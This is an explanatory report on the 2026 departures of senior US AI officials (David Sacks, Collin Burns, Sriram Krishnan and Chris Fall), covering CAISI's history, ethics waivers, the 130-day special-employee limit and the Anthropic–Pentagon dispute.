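# Departures of senior Trump administration AI officials in 2026

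## The posts and the reported count of three departures

On 20 July 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that Chris Fall was resigning as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests the most capable AI models. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* reported that he had held the job for about three months. Fall was the fourth senior official working on AI to leave the Trump administration since March. David Sacks, the president's lead adviser on AI, left in March. Collin Burns, Fall's predecessor at CAISI, left in April after four days in the job, and Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI policy adviser at the White House, left at the end of June.

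Some outlets covering Fall's exit nevertheless reported a third departure, but they did not all count the same people. Most of the confusion comes from conflating quite different kinds of jobs.

### The posts

"Czar" is Washington shorthand for an official whom the president puts in charge of a subject that cuts across departments. The title has no basis in statute, and the Senate does not vote on the appointment. A czar advises but cannot issue a regulation or a licence in his own name. Trump chose Sacks, a venture capitalist who had raised money for his campaign, as AI and crypto czar in December 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Trump said that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" in both fields and lead the president's council of outside science advisers. Sacks's influence rested on his access to the president. He served as a special government employee, a temporary official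 who may keep private work but may serve no more than 130 days in a year.

Krishnan ranked below Sacks and did similar work. The president also appoints the senior AI policy adviser without Senate confirmation, and this job too is purely advisory. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, credited him with shaping the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. As an example of such advice, the plan recommended more than 90 actions to federal agencies. More than 25 of these actions named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI, according to NIST (2026). It was up to the agencies to carry out the recommendations with the powers and money they already had.

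The director of CAISI works in the Commerce Department, several layers below the president. The department chooses the director without Senate confirmation, though the White House can intervene, as Burns's removal suggests. In 2024, then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo named the leadership team of CAISI's forerunner, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and in April 2026 a Commerce spokesman announced Fall's selection. The director has no legal power over AI companies. According to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, the centre's authority depends on voluntary cooperation. Developers have agreed to let it examine unreleased models, but no statute requires them to.

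The director of NIST, one level up, is also an under secretary of commerce. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee, which can take a long time. NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026) show that a Senate committee advanced the nomination of Arvind Raman, then dean of engineering at Purdue University, on 12 March, but that the full Senate had not voted by 27 March. Craig Burkhardt, the deputy director, had by then been acting director for 14 months. He told the visiting committee that he had concentrated on operations and had not tried to set NIST's long-term scientific agenda. This is usual for an acting head. Raman took office on 30 June.

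The NIST director has authority over the agency's staff, research and budget of about $1.8 billion, more than a third of which Congress earmarks for outside recipients. The director can give orders to CAISI but not to AI developers, and companies are free to ignore the standards NIST writes.

The national cyber director belongs on the list because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have become good at finding ways into computer systems. Congress created the post in 2021, and the president appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation. By law, the director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity, coordinates the agencies and reviews their cybersecurity budgets. The law doesn't give the director power to regulate AI companies. Sean Cairncross held the post in mid-2026. A letter that the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published on 30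 June gives some sense of his standing in AI policy. Senator Ted Budd had read reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. He addressed his questions to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, but not to Fall, who led CAISI.

None of these five officials could order a company to withdraw a model, but the commerce secretary could, at least through export controls, which require a government licence before a product or technology goes to foreign users. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter that led Anthropic to take down its Fable and Mythos models. The people who left in 2026 were advisers and testers, which limits what their departures could change directly, though advisers can have considerable influence over how a secretary uses such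 powers.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. Under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025). She left on 5 February 2025, just over two weeks after Trump returned to office. Within days the institute's staff missed a major AI summit in Paris, and Axios (2025) described the institute's work as waning.

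The administration kept the institute but changed its name, apparently after some hesitation over the word "safety". At the end of May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan that would have kept the word. An early draft of the press release left the institute's duties largely unchanged, including its international work. Days later, Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The title of his statement, shown on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page, called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". He complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

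The centre's institutional position changed little, but its emphasis shifted. Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, told NIST's advisory committee that the centre would stay within NIST and would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. In July 2025, Kratsios said in remarks reported by FedScoop that once the centre had produced its standards "the industry can coalesce around it" and companies could run all the evaluations they liked. By March 2026 the centre listed five areas of focus. The first was spreading AI through the American economy, and another was tracking competition with China. The centre continued safety testing under its new name, including tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons.

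It is harder to establish who led the centre between Kelly's exit and April 2026. Burkhardt was acting head of NIST, its parent agency, throughout. Andrew Kane, CAISI's chief of staff, spoke for the centre at the March 2026 meeting of NIST's advisory committee, and NIST did not mention a director in its presentation for that meeting. This does not prove the post was empty, since a director may send a deputy. Fall attended the same meeting as a guest from the Commerce Department, about four weeks before he became the centre's director.

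### The departures

The table covers the four officials who had left by the time of the July coverage.

| Name | Post | Dates | Manner of exit | Immediate successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto czar | Named December 2024; left March 2026 | Stepped down; continued as an outside adviser | None until Jay Clayton in October 2026 |
| Collin Burns | CAISI director | Four days in April 2026 | Pushed out over his ties to Anthropic | Chris Fall |
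| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House AI policy adviser | Left at the end of June 2026 | Resigned, with plans to start an AI policy institution | No single successor; influence spread to several officials |
| Chris Fall | CAISI director | Late April to July 2026 | Resigned; the department gave no reason | Arvind Raman, as acting director |

Cairncross left in November 2026, too late to figure in any of the July counts.

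### Which count is right

The clearest version of the count of three came from 张's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*. 张 described Fall as the third senior AI regulatory official to leave the administration that year and named Burns and Sacks as the other two, but wrongly wrote that Sacks had led CAISI before Burns. The headline also mislabels Fall as the "AI czar".

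Sacks never led CAISI. Trump gave him a White House job guiding policy, and he left it in March. 张 gave his correct title in the same sentence that put him in charge of the centre. CAISI is a unit of NIST, and Burkhardt was in charge of NIST during Sacks's last months in the White House. The mistake may have come from a hasty reading of the American coverage. For example, PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* relayed a CNBC report that Fall's exit left the White House without a clear point person on AI, then mentioned that nobody had replaced Sacks, and then named Burns as Fall's predecessor. Someone reading quickly could think the three men had held the same job in turn.

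Even with the error corrected, Sacks, Burns and Fall are three people who held senior AI posts and left them in 2026. The Next Web linked the same three and gave Sacks his proper title. But the list leaves out Krishnan, and it is hard to think of a definition that would include Sacks but not him, since both men advised on AI policy from the White House. Krishnan had announced his exit about six weeks before Fall's and had a new project to go to, which perhaps made him easier to overlook than Burns and Fall, who had both left CAISI within three months.

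Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* said instead that the administration had lost its third AI "testing chief" in about a year. It named only two, Fall and Burns. It also mentioned Sacks, but as an outside adviser arguing against a ban on Chinese models. If "testing chief" means head of the testing body, the best candidate for the third is Kelly, but she fits badly because she was a Biden-era appointee and left more than seventeen months before Fall did, while the body still had its old name. The outlet may instead have taken the number from coverage that counted Sacks and mislabeled it, since the headline's "AI leader" would fit him better than "testing chief" does.

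The most careful figure came from the government-technology outlet MeriTalk, which called Fall the second CAISI director to resign within three months. But that figure is right only if Burns was ever the director. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote on 23 April that the Commerce Department picked Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process", and a note under her article withdraws an earlier statement that Burns would be leaving CAISI. Her outlet, The Daily Signal, gave the same account in July in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. By that account, the department changed its mind about a hire, and Fall was the only director to leave.

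In the competing account, Burns had already started the job. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that he was asked to resign as director, and PYMNTS cited The Hill as reporting that this happened four days after he started. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a new federal employee can spend the first days on onboarding. The Commerce Department also had a motive to describe the episode as a change of plan, and an official there did so, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve. Two is therefore the better count of CAISI directors lost in 2026, although one had barely started.

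At least three heads of the testing body, under either of its names, have left since Trump returned to office. Kelly was the first, and the number would be higher if someone else held the post and left between her and Burns. The White House lost two AI advisers, Sacks and Krishnan. Across the White House and the Commerce Department, four senior AI officials left between March and July 2026, one more than the widely repeated count of three. Cairncross would make it five by December if the national cyber director counts as an AI official.

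## The departures of David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan from the White House

Sacks and Krishnan came to the White House from venture capital and worked closely together until Sacks left in March 2026. Sacks said he had used up the days the law allowed him to serve. Krishnan left three months later and gave no reason. Both men planned to stay involved in technology policy, so it is unclear how much the White House lost when they left.

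### The 130-day limit

Congress created the special government employee category in 1962 so that agencies could get temporary help from experts whose main jobs were elsewhere. Unlike regular federal employees, special government employees may take private pay for their government work. Sacks could therefore remain a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded in 2017, while he worked for the president.

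In exchange, the work has to be temporary. The 130-day cap applies to any 365 consecutive days and, as Bose explained for Reuters when Sacks left, limits days worked rather than the length of the appointment. Someone who works two days a week uses about 104 days a year and can in principle stay for years. Sacks, who started around Inauguration Day, 20 January 2025, could therefore still be czar 14 months later.

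*Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* (Cusick, 2007) explains when an employee can exceed the 130-day limit and keep the special status. Cusick was then director of the Office of Government Ethics, which issues guidance on federal conflict-of-interest rules. The hiring agency has to estimate in advance whether the employee will serve more than 130 days in the coming year. If it makes the estimate in good faith, the employee keeps the status for the whole year, even if he works longer. The agency needs a new estimate for the following year, and the days he actually worked bear on whether it can reasonably expect him to stay under the limit.

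Part of a day normally counts as a whole day, and weekends count too. If the government pays for even a few minutes of paperwork, that day counts. Unpaid tasks such as filling in forms, sending a short email about policy or reading an article for 15 minutes at home do not use up a day, although a day full of such emails should count. Cusick acknowledged that much depends on the good faith of the agency and the employee.

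### Questions about the count and the investments

On 17 September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six colleagues asked Sacks whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025). They calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on 29 May if he had worked every day since the inauguration, and on 25 July if he had worked only business days. Craft Ventures had said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar.

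The lawmakers asked for a list of those days and the name of the person counting them. They also asked whether Sacks answered official email from California, the area where Cusick's rules leave the most room for judgement. They wanted answers by 1 October. The White House did not respond to Nextgov's request for comment for its article *Democrats launch ethics investigation into AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025).

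The letter did not show that Sacks had exceeded the limit. The two dates depend on assumptions about his working week that Craft's account contradicts. The lawmakers also quoted Cusick's memo without mentioning that a good-faith estimate remains valid for the full year. Working too many days in 2025 would have made a second year hard to justify, but Sacks would probably have kept his status for the first.

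His explanation in March 2026 is also hard to reconcile with a simple yearly count. If his second year began on 20 January 2026, only 66 days of it had passed when he announced his exit, so he could not have worked another 130. He may have been counting over the previous 365 days, when an average of two and a half working days a week would have reached the limit. Or the White House may have dated his first year from a later start, or decided that it could not honestly forecast another year under the cap. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he had not served the 130 days consecutively, but gave no tally. The limit is a believable reason for leaving, but outsiders could not verify it.

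The dispute over Sacks's investments was more heated. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they have a waiver or other exemption. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Sacks a waiver for crypto. According to The Lever, it covered matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", which roughly means policy for the whole sector. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings since his appointment. A second waiver, in July, described sales of AI investments.

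Sacks gave up holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to a December 2025 NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Sacks responded on *All-In*, the podcast he continued to co-host while in office, that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of positions at a substantial cost to his net worth, and that the Office of Government Ethics had concluded he had no conflicts. He also said he had hired a defamation law firm to write to the New York Times, which was investigating his holdings. The newspaper stood by its reporting.

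Sacks's sales were large, but Clark objected mainly to what Sacks kept. The figure of 400 also doesn't measure how much he stood to gain. Nextgov noted that his remaining interests in Craft's funds made up a low percentage of his investment assets, though one ethics expert thought they could still be worth "a heck of a lot of money". The public had trouble checking such figures at first. In a May 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren complained that his financial disclosure form was not public and that nobody could verify the factual claims in the first waiver.

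### Sacks as czar and his move to the advisory council

Sacks wanted fewer rules for AI companies at home and more sales of American technology abroad. He made that case at an Amazon Web Services event in June 2025, as reported in Nextgov's *Trump's AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025). During his tenure, the administration loosened Biden-era restrictions on shipping AI chips to China.

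Sacks's main domestic success was an executive order, signed by Trump on 11 December 2025, that instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws the administration considered onerous. States had passed more than 100 AI laws, most of which targeted deepfakes or required companies to disclose more about their models. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent months lobbying for federal action against them. According to The Public's Radio, the White House shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it. He lacked the authority to push it through but had enough access to keep proposing it.

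The order also exposed a split among Trump's supporters. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, lobbied at Mar-a-Lago against Sacks's policies. He told NPR that Sacks's judgement bothered him more than Sacks's conflicts of interest, and accused Sacks of ignoring public safety.

On 20 March 2026 the White House released a national AI framework, which Sacks had called for. Six days later he told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee was over. An administration official then confirmed to Mitchell that Sacks was no longer czar. He said he would keep helping to advance the framework and would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, where he could make recommendations on subjects beyond AI.

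Co-chairing the council was not an entirely new job for Sacks. Trump had picked him for that role and for special advisor for AI and crypto in December 2024, and *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), Trump's order of January 2025, made the special advisor one of the council's two co-chairs. In March 2026 Sacks stepped down as special advisor but remained co-chair. Trump did not name the council's first 13 members until 25 March that year.

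The order reserved the co-chair's seat for the holder of the job that Sacks had just left. Trump may have changed the order or let Sacks keep his old title so that he could serve as co-chair, but the reports of Sacks's exit did not explain the arrangement.

The council advises the president and answers his requests for analysis. It can have up to 24 members, who serve without pay. The co-chairs can ask agencies for information but cannot tell them what to do, and the council will expire in January 2027 unless Trump extends it. The czar's job was also advisory, so Sacks gave up his place in daily policymaking but lost no formal power over companies or agencies.

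He also gained influential colleagues. Almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Only one was a university scientist, compared with eight of the 15 council members in Trump's first term.

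### Krishnan's work and his resignation

Krishnan had worked at Microsoft, Facebook, Twitter and Andreessen Horowitz, and had advised Musk on revamping Twitter after Musk bought it. When Trump announced Krishnan's appointment in December 2024, some Trump supporters objected to his support for skilled immigration. Trump put him in the White House science office and asked him to work closely with Sacks and help coordinate AI policy across the government.

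Krishnan's job involved a good deal of diplomacy and drafting. He joined American delegations to summits in France and India, and later listed the AI Action Plan, which he said he had helped "architect and publish", among the work he was proudest of. According to *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* (Brady, 2026), he also played a key role in writing the December 2025 order on state laws. In May 2026 he helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access to their models. Constantin wrote that officials would have 30 days to assess a model's capabilities and security risks before its release. Krishnan is hard to describe simply as an opponent of oversight, since he worked both to limit state regulation and to give federal testers access to the models.

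Krishnan announced on X on 6 June that he would leave at the end of the month. He thanked Trump and called Sacks the person he had worked with most closely. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) noted that he gave no reason.

On 2 June, four days before Krishnan announced his exit, Trump signed an order that directed agencies to ask AI developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary cybersecurity tests. Coverage of the exit also mentioned that Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies and that opposition to data centres was growing around the country. None of the reports said that Krishnan had left over the order, and his part in the May access agreement gives some reason to doubt that he objected to voluntary testing in principle.

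Krishnan's plans were clearer than his motives, though still vague. In the post, quoted in NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026), he wrote that America and its allies faced challenges over energy, data centres and access to AI, and that he planned on "building institutions" to help with them. Constantin reported that he planned to keep influencing AI policy through an outside institution. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* relayed a Bloomberg report that he also planned to remain an adviser. His words could describe an institution that helps allies get access to American AI or one that tries to shape federal policy, and the two could be quite different.

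### Who took over their work

Influence was passing to a broader group of officials and aides well before Clayton became czar in October. Axios described this shift in its June account of the White House's AI "power center".

Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House, was the closest to a successor. He had worked with Sacks and Krishnan to promote their AI policies in Congress and to have federal law override state AI laws. Axios wrote that he was said to be "carrying the torch" for them, but he had much less standing in the government than the others on the list.

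Lutnick had the most visible role because of the export controls on Anthropic. Some officials had previously considered him unreliable because he strayed from the administration's message and seemed unsure what his department could do. By mid-June, he was discussing wider access to advanced models with foreign governments at the G7 summit.

Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he had no direct responsibility for testing AI. Sources told Axios that companies and critical infrastructure operators trusted him. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI policy day to day, became involved when Bessent worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector. She helped reopen contact with Anthropic.

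This wider group did not always work well together. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely. Cairncross was also about to lose Thomas Lind, his head of policy.

The president's circle had gained authority over AI companies, since Lutnick and Bessent ran departments with legal powers that Sacks and Krishnan had never had. But AI was one subject among many for Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles, whereas it had been the main job of Sacks and Krishnan.

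### Lost expertise or a change of title

Axios wrote that Lind's exit would further deplete the administration's "technical expertise". That concern seems to apply more to Krishnan's departure than to Sacks's. Krishnan had spent much of his career at technology companies, and at the White House he negotiated with developers and foreign governments. Baasch could continue the legislative campaign, but Axios named no one who had taken over the rest.

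There is little direct evidence that Krishnan's exit led to worse decisions. The June confrontation with Anthropic began after he had announced his resignation but before he left, so his absence cannot explain it. If anything, it suggests that cabinet officials were already making the important decisions while he was there. The June reports of an outside institution and continued advice describe only plans, so they are weak evidence that he kept his influence.

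Sacks was still in contact with Trump almost two months after he stopped being czar. On 20 May 2026, the White House invited the leaders of several AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. The order would have set up government testing of advanced models before release. It was mild and disclaimed any mandatory authority, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all spoke with Trump between that night and the next morning, according to *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026). Trump then postponed the signing indefinitely, while some of the invited executives were still travelling to Washington.

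Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, reported that Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key role in lobbying against the order. An Axios source said that Sacks "hated it". But the same source said the main reason for the delay was Trump's own dislike of regulation. Sacks was also only one of three prominent opponents. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) relayed a Politico report that OpenAI had supported the order. It is impossible to say whether Trump would have signed if Sacks had stayed out of it, but the episode shows that Sacks could still reach the president when the decision was being made.

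Sacks's objections did not stop the order for long. Trump signed a version of it on 2 June, 12 days after the postponement, and it too relied on voluntary testing. Sacks was pressing his case the night before the postponed ceremony, which may reflect the access he had lost. As czar, he could have argued against the order while staff were drafting it. This is only an inference, since he may have been objecting for weeks.

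Critics still considered Sacks influential. In July, the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accused him of steering Trump's AI policy to benefit industry. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government. That month he was also arguing publicly against restrictions on Chinese models. His exit looks more like a change of title than a loss of influence, though Axios described him in June as stepping back from day-to-day involvement. Krishnan's exit was probably the greater practical loss, because his value lay in routine work that he could not easily do from outside.

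## Collin Burns's four days as CAISI director

Collin Burns started work as director of CAISI on Monday 20 April 2026, less than four weeks after Sacks left, and was out of the job by Thursday. He was an AI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, a company that the Trump administration had been fighting since February.

### Selection and research record

The Commerce Department chose Burns, but the published accounts don't name the official who picked him. His research suited the job. Before he joined OpenAI, he helped write MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that AI companies used for years to compare their models. In 2022, he and three colleagues tried to determine what a language model treats as true without relying on its answers, by searching its internal activity for a pattern that gave a statement and its negation opposite values.

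At OpenAI, Burns was the first author of a 2023 paper on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor to label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, which contained many mistakes. GPT-4 outperformed the small model. When the researchers also trained it to favor its own confident answers, it performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, but still worse than when trained on correct labels. Government testers face a similar problem because they have to judge models whose knowledge may exceed their own.

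Hansen reported in MeriTalk that, according to his LinkedIn profile, Burns had been a "member of technical staff" at Anthropic since December 2024. Anthropic gives that title to researchers and engineers of all kinds, so it gives little indication of which models he worked on.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models when the two sides disagreed over the terms of use. Anthropic did not allow the military to use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and its officials argued that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could combine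 scattered personal data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

In the last week of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and told him that if Anthropic did not drop the two limits by that Friday, the government would either label it a supply chain risk or use emergency production powers to force it to cooperate. Platformer compared the threat to an earlier dispute in which Republican attorneys general had argued that federal pressure on social media companies violated free speech.

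Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. The formal designation followed in early March. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, it relied on two federal statutes and restricted Anthropic's business with the military and its contractors. Congress had written such powers mainly to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging government systems, so using them against an American company over contract terms was unusual.

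Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in a parallel case declined to suspend the blacklisting while the litigation continued, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026). The dispute was still in court when Burns started at CAISI.

In an essay quoted by Transformer, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, called the dispute over the two contract terms the first major public debate about who should control frontier AI. Officials who saw the dispute that way could view hiring an Anthropic researcher to run the government's testing centre as giving the other side a government position.

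But the administration also needed Anthropic. The company had just developed Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access. Mitchell cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using it despite the blacklisting. On 17 April, the Friday before Burns started, Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles would discuss Mythos with Amodei. A week after Burns's removal, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) described the White House as "inching toward" working with the company again.

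The timing of Burns's removal is odd because officials forced out a former Anthropic employee while their colleagues were trying to repair relations with the company. The White House may have been divided, or it may have been willing to talk to Anthropic but not to let a recent Anthropic employee assess the company's models.

### From Monday to Thursday

Burns started on Monday and the White House pushed him out on Thursday, 23 April, according to the Washington Post's sources. One source said he was asked to resign that afternoon. The Post's article, published on Friday, 24 April, is the fullest account of the four days. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quoted its main points the next day.

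Mitchell's report, published the same Thursday, included a prepared statement from a Commerce Department spokesman praising Chris Fall as the next director. The department had therefore chosen Fall either before it asked Burns to resign or within hours of doing so.

The government confirmed much less than the Post reported:

| Claim | Who supported it |
|---|---|
| Fall would be the next director | Spokespeople for the Commerce Department and NIST |
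| The department had chosen Burns and then changed its mind | A Commerce Department official, speaking to Mitchell |
| The White House pushed Burns out | Several unnamed people, speaking to the Post |
| Officials were worried about his time at Anthropic | Two unnamed people, speaking to the Post |
| Some senior White House figures did not know about the choice in advance | One of those two people |

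The official who spoke to Mitchell gave no reason for the change and did not mention the White House. The department presented the decision as its own.

The Anthropic explanation is nevertheless quite likely to be right. Two people gave it to the Post, it fits the state of relations with Anthropic in April, and the department did not offer another. Later reports add little evidence, since outlets such as The Next Web, which gave the same explanation in July, may well have relied on the Post's sources. Ball wrote on social media that Burns had "obviously" lost the job because of his association with Anthropic, which suggests he was inferring this from the circumstances rather than repeating something he had heard.

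Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the specific justification for Burns's removal, and requested an answer by 1 September. Khanna (2026) called Burns a "respected AI researcher" and wrote only that "many believe" hostility to Anthropic was the cause.

### How the appointment broke down

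*Weekly 04-27-2026*, an issue of the policy newsletter Nimitz Tech, blamed the episode partly on a lack of internal vetting. That explanation is plausible but ambiguous. Hansen summarised the Post as reporting that the White House acted after it "realized" that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which suggests that officials uncovered something. But his job there was on his public LinkedIn profile, so the Commerce Department can hardly have missed it, and his experience at leading AI companies was presumably a large part of his appeal.

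The more likely failure was poor communication between the department and the White House. Without a Senate confirmation hearing, there was no obvious occasion to raise objections before Burns started, and the department could choose him without the White House's political staff paying much attention. If the Post's source was right, some senior figures learned of the choice only when it was too late to stop it quietly.

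"Some" means that others in the White House may have known and approved. Krishnan was still there, but Sacks was not, and a full-time czar would have been an obvious person for the department to consult. His absence may have made the mistake more likely, though none of the reporting makes that connection.

Burns had already given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country by the time the White House objected, according to Ball. If it had objected before he accepted the job, he would have lost only the opportunity.

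### The effect on recruitment

Ball called the removal a "dumb but predictable own goal" and wrote that Burns had been "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face". Ball's criticism carries some weight because he had worked for the same administration and broadly supported its AI policy, although he had sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon.

The recruitment argument is roughly that CAISI needs people who understand how the most capable models work and fail, and most of them work at a handful of companies that pay far more than the government can. Someone who moves to the Commerce Department usually gives up a large salary and perhaps stock worth even more. They might accept that for a few years of public service, but it is much harder to accept if the White House can end the job within a week because of a former employer. Applicants also can't easily judge the risk, because a company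 in favour when they apply may be out of favour when they start.

The government was already short of technical experts. In 2025, Lawfare described how staff losses were reducing capacity at NIST and the AI Safety Institute. Nimitz Tech connected Burns's removal to a broader difficulty in attracting technical talent.

Still, one dismissal is weak evidence of a lasting effect. Anthropic's feud with the administration was unusual, and a researcher at Google or OpenAI might reasonably have expected to be treated differently. The department also replaced Burns immediately, although Fall had spent his career in government, academia and a research nonprofit, not at an AI company. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader. Candidates may have been reluctant after Burns's dismissal, but the administration may also have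 had little wish to fill the post.

### The case for keeping a recent Anthropic employee out

There was also a reason to object to Burns that was unrelated to the feud. CAISI's director helps decide which models the centre tests, how rigorously it tests them and what it does with the results. In April 2026 one of its most important subjects was Mythos, which had been built by people who were Burns's colleagues a few weeks earlier. He would have overseen its assessment, and even a scrupulous director might have been too lenient, or too harsh in an effort to look fair.

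Anthropic's competitors also had a stake in who ran CAISI. Fortune (2026) reported that by early May several of them had agreed to let CAISI examine their unreleased models, and that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. A director sees commercially valuable secrets through these evaluations and may later return to the industry. Because companies take part voluntarily, a rival that distrusted the director could stop cooperating. However, none of the coverage reported that a competitor had complained about Burns.

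Federal ethics rules deal with part of this problem. If Burns had sold or given up all his Anthropic stock, as Ball's account suggests, he no longer had the most direct financial conflict. A separate impartiality rule would still have applied. Under that rule, officials should normally stay out of a specific matter involving an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would question their fairness, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Burns could have left tests of Anthropic's models to a deputy until the spring of 2027.

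That arrangement would have been awkward at a centre whose most urgent work concerned Anthropic. It would also have addressed only part of the problem, because the rule does not automatically bar an official from handling a former employer's competitors. The Commerce Department could have authorised him to take part in everything, but then the public would have had to trust its judgement that he was impartial.

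The government had accepted a milder version of this risk before. In 2024 it put Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI, in charge of designing and conducting tests of the most advanced models, as Axios (2024) reported. The institute then agreed to test OpenAI's models. But Christiano had left OpenAI about three years before his appointment, while Burns came almost straight from Anthropic and was to run the whole centre. The precedent therefore supports hiring from the laboratories more than it supports hiring people who have just left them.

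The conflict of interest was therefore real, but it poorly explains the White House's actions. The Post's sources described concern about a company that had fought the administration, not about the fairness of the tests. The White House had also granted Sacks ethics waivers. The conflict was foreseeable from the day the department first considered Burns, so it should have been dealt with before he gave up his old job.

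The political objection also faded sooner than the ethical one would have. Relations between the administration and Anthropic worsened again in June, when Lutnick used export controls against the company's models, but by the start of September he was telling Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side". Under the impartiality rule, Burns would still have had to wait more than seven months before he could routinely handle its models.

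## Chris Fall's appointment and resignation

Chris Fall, whom the Commerce Department chose to replace Burns, came from research management rather than a company that builds frontier models, so he lacked both Burns's conflict of interest and his inside knowledge. He led CAISI from late April until his resignation became public on 20 July 2026. A department official then said the appointment had always been temporary, which the department had not mentioned in April.

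### A career in research management

Fall had spent most of the previous 14 years running research programmes for the federal government or for organisations close to it. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) gives the fullest chronology. At the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, Fall headed the international liaison office from 2012 to 2013, then was deputy director of research until 2014 and acting chief scientist from 2017 to 2018. He also worked on defence programmes and national security in the White House science office.

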